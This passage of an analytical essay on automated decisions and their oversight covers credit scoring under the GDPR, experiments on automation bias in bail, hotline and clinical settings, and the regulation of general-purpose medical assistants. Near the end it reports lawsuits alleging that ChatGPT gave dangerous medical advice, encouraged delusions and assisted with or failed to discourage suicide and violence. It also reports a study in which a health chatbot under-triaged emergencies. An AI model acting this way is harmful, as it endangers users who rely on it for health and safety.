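The car finance company relies on the score less than the online lender does, even though it refuses almost everyone with a low score. Most of those applicants also fail its income rules, and the score changes the outcome for only five of them. To measure reliance, a court should ask the lender to reassess a sample of past applications without the score. That is easy if the lender uses written rules. If staff decide, other employees would have to reassess the files without knowing the score.

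Even a good measurement wouldn't show how much reliance counts as strong. Perhaps 60 refusals in 100 is enough and five isn't, but the ruling gives no guidance on 15. The lack of a threshold is a weakness of the test but not a reason to abandon it. Courts often apply standards such as "reasonable" or "significant" without a percentage attached, and make them more precise case by case. The case before the Court was also easy, because refusal was almost certain. And if the threshold were a fixed figure, lenders could arrange to stay just below it.

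### Explaining the score

In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court ruled on what an applicant can learn about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good.

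The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied but need not disclose its algorithm, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. The agency cannot use trade secrets as a reason to withhold information from the competent authority or court, which must weigh both sides' interests. SCHUFA's reply to OQ, a score and a broad outline, would probably not meet this standard.

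The lender's formula from the dispute over logistic regression gave one applicant a 23% probability of default, above the lender's limit of 20%. Without her one missed payment, the figure would have been 12%. This would be a useful explanation for the agency to give her, because she would know which entry to check and that correcting it could change the result. One such comparison reveals little about the formula, though a competitor who collected enough of them could work out the weights.

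The agency can't explain the 20% limit, because the lender chose it. Like the treatment threshold in medicine, the limit reflects a value judgement, here about how many good customers to turn away to avoid one bad loan. The applicant therefore needs information about the probability from the agency and about the limit from the lender. Treating the score as a decision closes the gap on the agency's side, but the score still doesn't fully explain why she was refused.

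### The proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

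The Council, which represents the member states, has changed course more than once. An early draft dropped the amendment, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Barczentewicz (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that a rewritten Article 22 was back by May 2026, but with the old "right not to be subject". He concludes that this preserves the prohibition in principle from the SCHUFA ruling. The draft would also have the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, set out criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22. The Board could use these to clarify "draws strongly". Barczentewicz, who favours a more permissive law, thinks the Board already has too much power to interpret the GDPR.

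The dispute over contracts may matter more to lenders. A human could decide on almost any loan, so the exception for contracts would hardly ever apply if "necessary" meant that only a machine could decide. The Commission wanted the article itself to rule out that reading. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from 22 June, rules it out only in the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding in the same way. It adds that where several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should choose the less intrusive one. The clarification is sensible for a lender handling thousands of small loans, because applicants would keep their right to human intervention. It doesn't address whether an agency can rely on a contract between the applicant and someone else.

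According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Until the two agree on a text, the current Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply.

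## Experiments on whether recommendations sway people more than predictions

The banks in the SCHUFA case had decided in advance to refuse people with low scores. A nurse or a judge who sees a score usually has no such policy, and may follow it, question it or ignore it. The case for graded oversight is based on the assumption that each step from information to advice takes more judgement away from people. If so, people should follow a recommendation more readily than a prediction, and should cope worse when the recommendation is wrong. Researchers have tested parts of this in laboratories, online surveys and courts.

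### When the automation stops working

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments in which people did the same task with different amounts of automated help. The tasks included air traffic control and supervising drones. Most participants were students. The researchers ranked the conditions by Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages and by how much the machine did within each stage. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between the amount of automation and people's performance.

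More automation went with better performance as long as it worked (an average correlation of 0.51). When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had received more help did worse (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger (0.68 and −0.90) in the six experiments that compared machines that only analysed information with machines that also selected an action. The researchers concluded that failure is most likely to hurt performance once automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions. Mara's device analyses information when it gives the 30% forecast and selects an action when it gives the advice to eat.

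The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It appears to rest on only two experiments, because the other four did not test a breakdown. A rank correlation also depends only on the order of the conditions, so it can be close to −1 even if the loss in performance is small. More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance with a reasonably complex system.

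A breakdown is also a different failure from bad advice. If Mara's app goes blank, she knows she is on her own, and the outcome depends on whether she can still judge when to eat. If the app wrongly tells her to eat, she first has to notice the mistake. Automation bias concerns bad advice, so testing for it requires a machine that keeps working and is sometimes wrong.

### The same output as a flag and as advice

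*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) is the closest test of the ladder. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians and 516 lay people online and showed each person eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Every call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to send either medical help or the police. They randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

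One group decided without help. The others saw the output of GPT-2, a language model that the researchers had trained in two versions. The biased version suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, and the unbiased version did not. Some participants saw the output as advice ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw a flag on calls that the model had marked for risk of violence, and no flag where it would have advised medical help.

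The table shows how strongly people followed the model. Each figure is an odds ratio, which is the odds that someone called the police when the model pointed to the police, divided by the odds when it pointed to medical help. A ratio of 1 means the output made no difference.

| Who decided, and what they saw | Unbiased model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, advice | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| Clinicians, flag | 1.57 | 0.87 |
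| Lay people, advice | 2.87 | 3.82 |
| Lay people, flag | 1.18 | 0.99 |

If clinicians call the police in 30% of cases when the biased model suggests medical help, an odds ratio of 2.82 means they call them in about 55% of cases when it suggests calling the police. With the flag, the corresponding figure is 27%, and the difference from 30% could easily be due to chance.

Adam and colleagues detected no difference in how clinicians or lay people treated the groups of men without AI. When clinicians received biased advice, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. When participants received biased flags, the study found no significant disparity among clinicians or lay people.

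The evidence that people follow advice more than flags is stronger than the evidence that flags prevent discrimination. For clinicians who used the biased model, the 95% confidence intervals for following advice (1.81 to 4.40) and following flags (0.57 to 1.33) don't overlap. The intervals for the disparity between African-American and white men overlap widely (1.06 to 2.25 with advice, 0.76 to 1.65 with flags). Flags may have reduced that disparity, but the experiment had too few clinicians, only about 80 or 90 in each group, to show it clearly.

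Lay people largely ignored the flags even when the model was unbiased, so while they avoided the bad suggestions, they also lost the benefit of the good ones. Clinicians made some use of the unbiased model's flags but none of the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found it unreasonable to call the police as often as the biased model implied.

It is less clear how the flags differed from the advice. The instructions told participants to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent, so anyone who believed the flag already knew what to do, and the advice didn't make a value judgement for them. The experiment shows that wording matters, which is useful for designers. It doesn't test the step from a probability to a decision, where Mara and Tom should act differently even though they accept the same probability.

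Flags reflect values too. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper, argues that purely descriptive systems can favour some goals over others, even though they leave people to decide how to use the information. In the hotline experiment, someone had chosen to flag violence. Flagging the risk of suicide in the same calls might have drawn attention to the caller's safety instead.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation to a risk level

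A change in Kentucky law came close to separating the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. A court officer phones the judge with details of the case. In early 2011, these could include the defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high) for being rearrested or failing to appear in court. The officer calculated this level from a 12-question checklist, mostly about criminal history.

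In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31% among defendants at low or moderate risk. There was no similar rise among those at high risk, for whom the law made no recommendation.

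Part of this increase might have come from the predictions, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she estimates that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 30–40% for cases near the border between moderate and high risk. She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors at all. Judges learned nothing new about them from the label "low risk", yet release without money bail still rose by about 15 points.

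This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions when the prediction stays the same, but automation bias is probably not the reason. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistake is visible only if the judge releases someone who then offends or disappears. Nobody can tell whether a person in jail would have behaved well outside. Albright argues that the recommendation made leniency safer for judges, because they could share the blame with the legislature that wrote it. Judges may have become more lenient because of this protection, without trusting the checklist any more than before.

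Even after the change, judges used their discretion to demand money bail in more than half of the cases where the law advised against it. The American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people were incarcerated, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. Judges could require money bail less often without much reducing incarceration, because some of the people they released without it would otherwise have paid and gone home anyway.

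The opposite change took place in US immigration detention. Albright cites a study by Hausman, who found that release rates fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release people. The predictions changed at the same time, so it's unclear from this case how much of the fall was due to removing the recommendations.

### Bare numbers that change decisions

A prediction without advice may still influence people's judgement. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) tested this with 2,140 lay people in the United States. Half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the other half considered applicants for government home-improvement loans. All participants saw a description of the person, and some also saw a predicted risk between 0% and 100%, in steps of ten, without any suggestion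 of what to do.

In the threshold model, a new forecast should change a person's estimate of the probability but not their threshold for action. To measure these separately, Green and Chen asked some participants to estimate risks and others to make decisions. Asking the same people to do both would have drawn their attention to risk whether or not they saw the tool. Green and Chen treated the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

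For loans, the tool made participants' estimates of the risk of default more accurate and much lower, with the average falling from 38.5% to 24.3%. In a simulation, Green and Chen calculated that rejections would have dropped to 14.9% if the tool had changed only the estimates. Rejections instead stayed about the same (22.1% without the tool and 23.1% with it), because seeing a number also made participants less willing to accept the same risk. At an estimated risk of 30%, participants without the tool rejected 8.7% of applicants, and those with it rejected 18.8%.

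The decision-makers did respond to the tool, since applicants whose estimated risk fell further did better than the others. The researchers' regression also implies that an applicant whose estimated risk had not changed would have faced a rejection rate about 7 points higher with the tool than without it. The decision-makers may have paid less attention to the tool than the estimators, who earned a bonus for accuracy. That would explain why rejections didn't fall, but not why the tool would raise the rejection rate for an applicant whose estimated risk stayed the same.

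For defendants, the tool instead made participants more sensitive to differences in risk. They became 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain someone with an estimated risk of 30% and 8.7 points more likely to detain someone with an estimated risk of 60%. In the simulation, this change alone widened the gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 points, because Black defendants had higher estimated risks on average.

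Participants didn't seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen the tool expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. Green and Chen did not include a group that received explicit advice, so their experiment can't show whether advice would have influenced people more. It does show that a tool's maker can leave out the recommendation and still influence the value judgement. Participants were given no percentage for what a family gains from a repaired roof, and perhaps a number for one consideration makes the others easier to forget.

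Diagnoses can mislead professionals more directly. Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems and asked whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. A standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, and a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023).

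The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians did not recover from the drop in accuracy, even though the explanations explicitly showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which explanations also added little when the AI was right. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when the software also highlighted the parts of the image behind that prediction. The second increase was not statistically significant.

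These results raise doubts about the US rule that exempts some software if a doctor can review the basis of its recommendations. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study saw part of that basis but did not use it to correct the error. The rule requires more than a highlighted image, including descriptions of the data and the validation, so the study doesn't show that every form of review fails. But it is a reason to test whether doctors catch errors when they have the documentation a maker provides. The FDA expects such testing only in some cases.

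### Risk scores in a Wisconsin court

Judges in real courts are accountable for the result and know more about the case than survey participants, who see little beyond a short description and the machine's output. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed what they describe as the first randomised trial of risk scores in a criminal court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received a printout only in even-numbered cases. It contained three risk scores, a recommendation for or against cash bail, and the arrested person's criminal history.

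The printout seemed to make almost no difference. Judges released people without cash bail in 705 of 948 cases with the printout (74.4%) and in 705 of 943 cases without it (74.8%).

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the tool's recommendation. Judges agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they had not seen it and in 75.5% when they had, so seeing it may have changed about one decision in 18. This small effect cancelled out in the totals because some decisions became harsher and others more lenient. The decisions did not become more accurate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

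Because judges saw the scores and the recommendation together, the trial can't separate their effects. But it does limit how much influence we can assume a recommendation has on an experienced official. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the wider literature and concluded that AI aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Albright's result is less of an exception than it sounds, because the change she found is modest in absolute terms, though large relative to the base. Near the border between moderate and high risk, her unadjusted estimate is a rise of 6.2 percentage points from a base of 16%.

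Chouldechova and co-authors (2022) studied child protection staff who answer a hotline and decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. After the agency introduced a risk tool, staff decisions moved closer to its assessments. Scores can thus influence professionals in daily work as well as in surveys, although closer agreement might mean either deference or better-informed decisions.

### A probability with an alarm attached

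Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a US company that sells patient-record software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis. The score is a prediction, but it works as an instruction once a hospital pages a nurse whenever it reaches 6 and expects the nurse to examine the patient.

Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in 2021. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. With the alarm set at 6, which was within the range that Epic recommended, the results were as follows:

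| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The alarm would have missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, compared with about 5% of those it did not flag. A nurse who answered every page would have examined about seven patients without sepsis for each one with it. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures are for an old version.

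Catching one case of sepsis may justify seven needless examinations without justifying seven needless courses of antibiotics. The hospital makes this judgment when it chooses the cut-off and the response, and the nurse who gets the page sees neither choice. Staff can also learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong, which is the opposite of automation bias. A regulator who classed the software as a mere prediction would miss both problems, since they arise from the cut-off, the page and the protocol.

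### Expertise, time pressure and newer models

Training offers limited protection against being swayed. Clinicians in the hotline experiment followed biased advice almost as readily as lay people did. Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges sentenced defendants in simulated cases. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a wealthier one. The Wisconsin judges, by contrast, overruled the tool in about a quarter of cases. They had a police officer's sworn account and often heard from lawyers on both sides, and this other information may explain their independence as much as their experience does.

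Independent judgement isn't always an advantage, either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90% of the bail judges studied were worse than the algorithm at predicting misconduct when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. A judge who overrides the algorithm because a defendant would lose their job if jailed may be making a value judgement that this comparison can't assess. Still, the finding weakens the assumption that an output does harm whenever it takes judgement away from a person.

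The FDA relies on the claim that urgency makes automation bias worse, but these studies leave the effect of time pressure largely untested. Adam and colleagues described emergencies but excluded anyone who finished the survey in under five minutes, which removed the people who had rushed. Bail judges often decide within minutes, but none of the court studies compared hurried decisions with unhurried ones. The effect of stakes is also largely untested. Recommendations had smaller effects in the Wisconsin court than in the hotline survey, but the two also differed in the information available, the people deciding and the quality of the tool.

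The studies comparing predictions with recommendations are also old. Adam and colleagues ran their experiment in 2021 with GPT-2, which is far weaker than current language models, and Kentucky changed its law in 2011. Newer trials often test something else. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, proposed a plan, and then worked with an AI system. The researchers randomly varied whether the patient was a white man or a Black woman, but not whether the AI gave a probability or advice.

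A direct test would give doctors the same cases and the same language model, and randomly assign them to see a probability, a recommendation or both. Some outputs should be wrong, and some doctors should have a strict time limit. The cases should also include patients like Mara and Tom, who need different actions despite having the same probability. Researchers could then see whether advice makes doctors overlook errors or what the patient wants.

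## General assistants that measure, infer and recommend in one conversation

Most of the experiments showed people one kind of output at a time. A *general assistant* is a chatbot or agent that a company builds on a general-purpose model and does not limit to one task. It can produce every kind of output within five minutes, and the user's questions determine the order.

### One potassium result

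Daniel, a hypothetical 61-year-old patient, has heart failure and takes ramipril and spironolactone, two drugs that can raise potassium. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, he uploads a new blood report to an assistant and asks what it means. The assistant tells him that his potassium is 5.9 mmol/L, which is above the laboratory's range, and that his drugs are the most likely cause. It advises him to go to urgent care that evening because high potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. It then offers to book an appointment, and he accepts.

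| What the assistant does | Kind of output | A possible error | How someone could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 5.9 mmol/L off the report | Measurement, copied from the laboratory | It takes the figure from the column for last year's test | Look at the report |
| Names the drugs as the likeliest cause | Inference | The blood sample was damaged and his potassium is normal | Repeat the blood test |
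| Advises urgent care this evening | Recommendation | The repeat test could have waited until Monday | Compare the advice with guidelines and with what Daniel wants |
| Books the appointment | Decision | The centre it chose cannot test blood in the evening | Phone the centre |

Daniel can check the first step most easily, since he has the report in front of him. But the reported number can be wrong even if the assistant copies it correctly. Red blood cells contain far more potassium than the fluid around them, so cells that burst in the tube raise the result. Laboratories often add a note when this happens, and an assistant that reads only the column of results would miss it.

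The advice could be wrong even if everything before it is right. UK Kidney Association guidance generally recommends a repeat test within three days for a well patient with an unexpected result of 5.5 to 5.9, and urgent hospital assessment from 6.5. Daniel's heart failure and drugs may justify more caution. Suppose there is a 2% chance that his potassium will reach a dangerous level over the weekend. Under the threshold formula, he should go this evening only if the benefit of going when it matters is more than 49 times the burden of a needless trip. The choice may be easy for someone who lives near the centre but hard for someone who would have to leave a disabled partner alone, and the assistant hasn't asked about Daniel's circumstances.

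A misreading in the other direction is worse. If the assistant reads 5.9 as 3.9, it tells Daniel that his potassium is normal. The conversation ends without advice or a booking, so an inspector who reviewed only the assistant's recommendations would never see it.

### How a follow-up question changes the output

If Daniel had asked only for his potassium level, the assistant could have just reported the measurement, 5.9. When he asks what caused it, he gets an inference, and when he asks whether the assistant would wait until Monday, he gets a recommendation. He can then return to measurements by asking for his last three results. The product and its label stay the same throughout. By contrast, the maker of Mara's glucose app fixed in advance what the app would display and when.

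The wording may not reveal the change either. "Most people with your result and your drugs have a repeat test the same day" is worded as a statistic, but Daniel will probably take it as advice. The FDA raises this problem in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency thinks an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should".

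Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency also asks how to treat conversations that become more directive as they go on. Innolitics adds that the FDA would judge such a product on realistic courses of conversation. These are the right unit to test, but a great many are possible. If each of six questions can call for any of the four kinds of output, there are 4,096 possible sequences, before counting differences in wording or patients.

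### Intended purpose without a particular purpose

Medical device law and the AI Act both start from the use the maker declares. This works for a glucose app, whose maker can state its purpose in a sentence, but the maker of a general assistant may say only that it helps with everyday questions. A regulator will find no medical purpose if they take that statement literally, but hundreds if they count everything the assistant can do.

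*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) traces the difficulty of evaluating general assistants to how they are built. A predictive system has one task, so an evaluator knows what to score and which inputs to expect, and another evaluator can repeat the test. A generative model is trained on a broad objective, such as predicting missing words, and users then apply it to tasks that nobody specified. Benchmark results may be a poor guide to how the model performs on any one of those tasks, because prompts and later training can change its performance.

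Regulators who want one rule for all these uses tend to base it on features the uses share, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Wang and Barocas call such rules broad in scope but shallow, and recommend regulating uses and their effects. A regulator would then focus on medical advice instead of the model's size. But someone would still have to decide when Daniel's conversation became medical advice, and whom to hold responsible for it.

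Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, an AI system would be classified as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out the uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk. The Commission would count those uses as part of what the system is for, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do (general principles, paragraph 12).

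Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all of a provider's materials, so a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples, advertising or positioning promote the excluded use. Under the draft, a company that advertises an assistant for "any question" probably could not rely on an exclusion of medical triage on page nine of its terms. An exclusion would probably hold if the company stated it prominently, showed no medical examples, and made its assistant decline to judge how urgent a symptom is.

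Paragraph 12 therefore removes the advantage of being vague about a system's intended purpose. One objection is that it stretches the word "intended". Two paragraphs earlier, the Commission distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside that purpose, yet paragraph 12 treats foreseeability as a reason to count a use as intended. The Commission's reading is still defensible, because someone who asks a medical question of a product sold to answer any question isn't misusing it.

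It is less clear that paragraph 12 would cover Daniel's conversation. Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients, and telling him to go to urgent care that evening resembles triage. A provider could reply that the entry concerns systems that hospitals and emergency services use. An assistant could also be high-risk through device law, but only if it is a medical device that a notified body must assess. Guidelines on the AI Act cannot change the Medical Device Regulation's own definition of intended purpose. An assistant might therefore become high-risk because it can rank job applicants, while its medical advice remained outside device law.

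The classification would also apply to the whole system, so it would not change when Daniel moved from asking for a number to asking for advice. The easiest way for a provider to avoid the classification might be to make the assistant refuse such requests. But a refusal is also risky for somebody with a potassium of 5.9 and nobody to ask until Monday.

According to the Commission, an organisation that gives a general system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that set up an ordinary assistant to triage its patients would take on these duties. Daniel would not, because the Act does not treat someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer. If the provider has properly excluded triage and he asks for it anyway, nobody takes on the high-risk duties for the answer. A test based on reliance, like the one in the SCHUFA ruling, would at least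 take account of whether people act on such answers.

### The FDA and chatbots

In the United States, software that gives medical recommendations to patients generally counts as a device, but only if its maker intends it for a medical use. Innolitics quotes the FDA as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The August paper leaves open whether a general assistant counts as a device.

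The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI in medical devices, and met again on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, the FDA acknowledged that its procedures suit static devices better than products that change rapidly. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none for a mental health condition. The few digital mental health devices on the market did not use AI, and most were prescription-only additions to a clinician's care. Anyone who discussed depression with a chatbot was therefore using a product the FDA had not authorised for that purpose.

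The August 2026 paper describes how the agency might examine a generative product that does count as a device. It borrows from the way medicine examines doctors, with tests of separate skills followed by confirmation in realistic practice. Innolitics lists ten areas for testing, and several correspond to steps in Daniel's conversation:

- Handling quantities covers unit conversions and implausible values, which bears on the reading of 5.9.
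- Calibration treats false confidence as a safety failure, which bears on the explanation of its cause.
- Escalation covers both sending people to care needlessly and reassuring them too much, which bears on the advice.
- Agentic competence includes human checkpoints before irreversible actions, which bears on the booking.

This uses the ladder better than assigning one level of oversight to each rung, because the examiners would look for the errors typical of each rung. They would also test the finished product, not just the underlying model. The FDA suggests confirming the results in stages, for example by running the device silently alongside real care before anyone acts on its output. Arnold & Porter notes that the agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Some version of that trade seems unavoidable for products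 with so many possible conversations, but early users would bear more of the risk.

The FDA might not regulate the booking at all. According to Hall Render, the agency thinks that some agents for care coordination and patient outreach fall outside its jurisdiction. The only step that takes effect by itself could then receive the least scrutiny. That may be sensible for an ordinary appointment, which Daniel can cancel, but it is harder to accept if the choice of centre determines whether he gets a blood test that evening.

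Sources disagree about whether the FDA has already cleared a device built on a large language model. MedTech Dive writes that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". Innolitics reports that the agency cleared a product called UpDoc on 23 December 2025, and gives the clearance number. It describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a deterministic protocol, supervised by a clinician. Both accounts could be roughly right if MedTech Dive does not count products whose medical logic follows fixed rules. Either way, UpDoc is too narrow to set much precedent for an assistant that answers questions on any subject.

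*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a campaign by health care providers for the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The providers argue that developers are best placed to evaluate the devices. Their argument is even stronger for Daniel, who has no clinician in the conversation and cannot test the assistant himself. But a rule about devices would help him only if his assistant counted as a device. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

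### Health features and a lawsuit

Companies have built features for people in Daniel's situation. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a separate health section of its chatbot in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. Users could connect medical records and wellness apps, and OpenAI suggested using the section to understand recent test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI said it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and did not initially offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

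Days later, Anthropic published *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences*. US subscribers to its paid plans could let its assistant, Claude, read their health records and laboratory results through outside services. Anthropic said Claude could summarise a medical history, explain test results in plain language and find patterns in health data. It also said Claude would acknowledge uncertainty and refer users to health professionals for personal guidance.

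Both companies described their features mainly as help with understanding information, which places the features near the bottom of the ladder. But explaining a potassium of 5.9 to someone with heart failure involves an inference, and he will probably ask what to do next. Under the reasoning of paragraph 12, a regulator would compare OpenAI's disclaimer with the uses it promotes on the same page. Whether the phrase "understand recent test results" promotes diagnosis is debatable.

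US states are using a different kind of law. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, in Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

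The claims in these suits are still allegations. The advantage of their approach is that a court can compare what a company told the public with how the product behaved, without first deciding whether a message was an inference or a recommendation. But courts usually act after the harm has occurred.

### What happens when the public asks

A good assistant could still leave Daniel badly informed if he tells it too little or misunderstands the answer. Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study with 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom. Each participant read medical scenarios, named the conditions that might explain them and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever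 sources they would normally use.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% on average | 56.3% on average |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

Participants who used models did no better than the control group on either task. Bean and colleagues found that participants often gave the models incomplete information, and sometimes left the right condition out of their final answer even though a model had mentioned it. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain and got opposite advice.

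The first row of the table gives the ladder some support, because the same models were much better at inferring than at recommending. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since a model could name several conditions but could give only one level of care. The drop from the first row to the second matters more to regulators, because someone who tested only the models would have greatly overestimated how many people they would help to identify a condition.

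Current models are far stronger than the three in the study, so its percentages are out of date. Better models may ask for missing information and explain themselves more clearly, which would reduce the gap. But higher scores on written cases would not show that they do this, because the earlier models also scored well on those cases.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's health feature itself, using 60 written cases with varied details to obtain 960 responses. The feature recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended too low a level of care in 52% of emergency cases. Because researchers supplied the cases, the test leaves out the mistakes and useful follow-up questions of real patients, and it covers an early version of the feature. Still, it shows that too little urgency can be as much of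 a problem as the excess caution in Daniel's case.

### Labelling or routing each output

One remedy is to classify each message instead of the product. The assistant could mark a passage as "from your report", "possible explanation", "advice" or "action". A provider could also have another model or a clinician check advice before it reaches the user, while sending copied numbers straight through.

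In Daniel's conversation, the label on 5.9 could link to the exact place in the report, and he would notice if the figure came from last year's column. His question about waiting until Monday would trigger the stricter check, even though the product had not changed. Oversight based on a single declared purpose could not adjust in this way.

A router that treats readings as harmless gives its lightest check to the most dangerous error, reading a potassium level of 5.9 as 3.9. It would also miss an omitted warning, because an assistant that reports 5.9 and stops has given only an accurate reading. Sentences such as "Your potassium is dangerously high at 5.9" are hard to route because they contain a reading and an inference and, for most people, imply an action.

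If a classifier recognised 95% of recommendations and an assistant gave a million a day, 50,000 would still escape the stricter check. Labels could also lead users to dismiss correct warnings, as Daniel might if one were labelled "possible explanation". Similarly, lay people in the crisis hotline experiment largely ignored flags.

### Separating evidence, advice and confidence

Dixon's scheme for organisations, which separates evidence, recommendation and confidence, can be applied to the same conversation. For Daniel, the evidence would be the reading and the probabilities of its possible causes, the recommendation would be to go this evening, and the confidence might be a phrase such as "I'm quite sure". The stated confidence would count for little, which would catch an assistant that sounds certain about the drugs when it has not considered a damaged sample.

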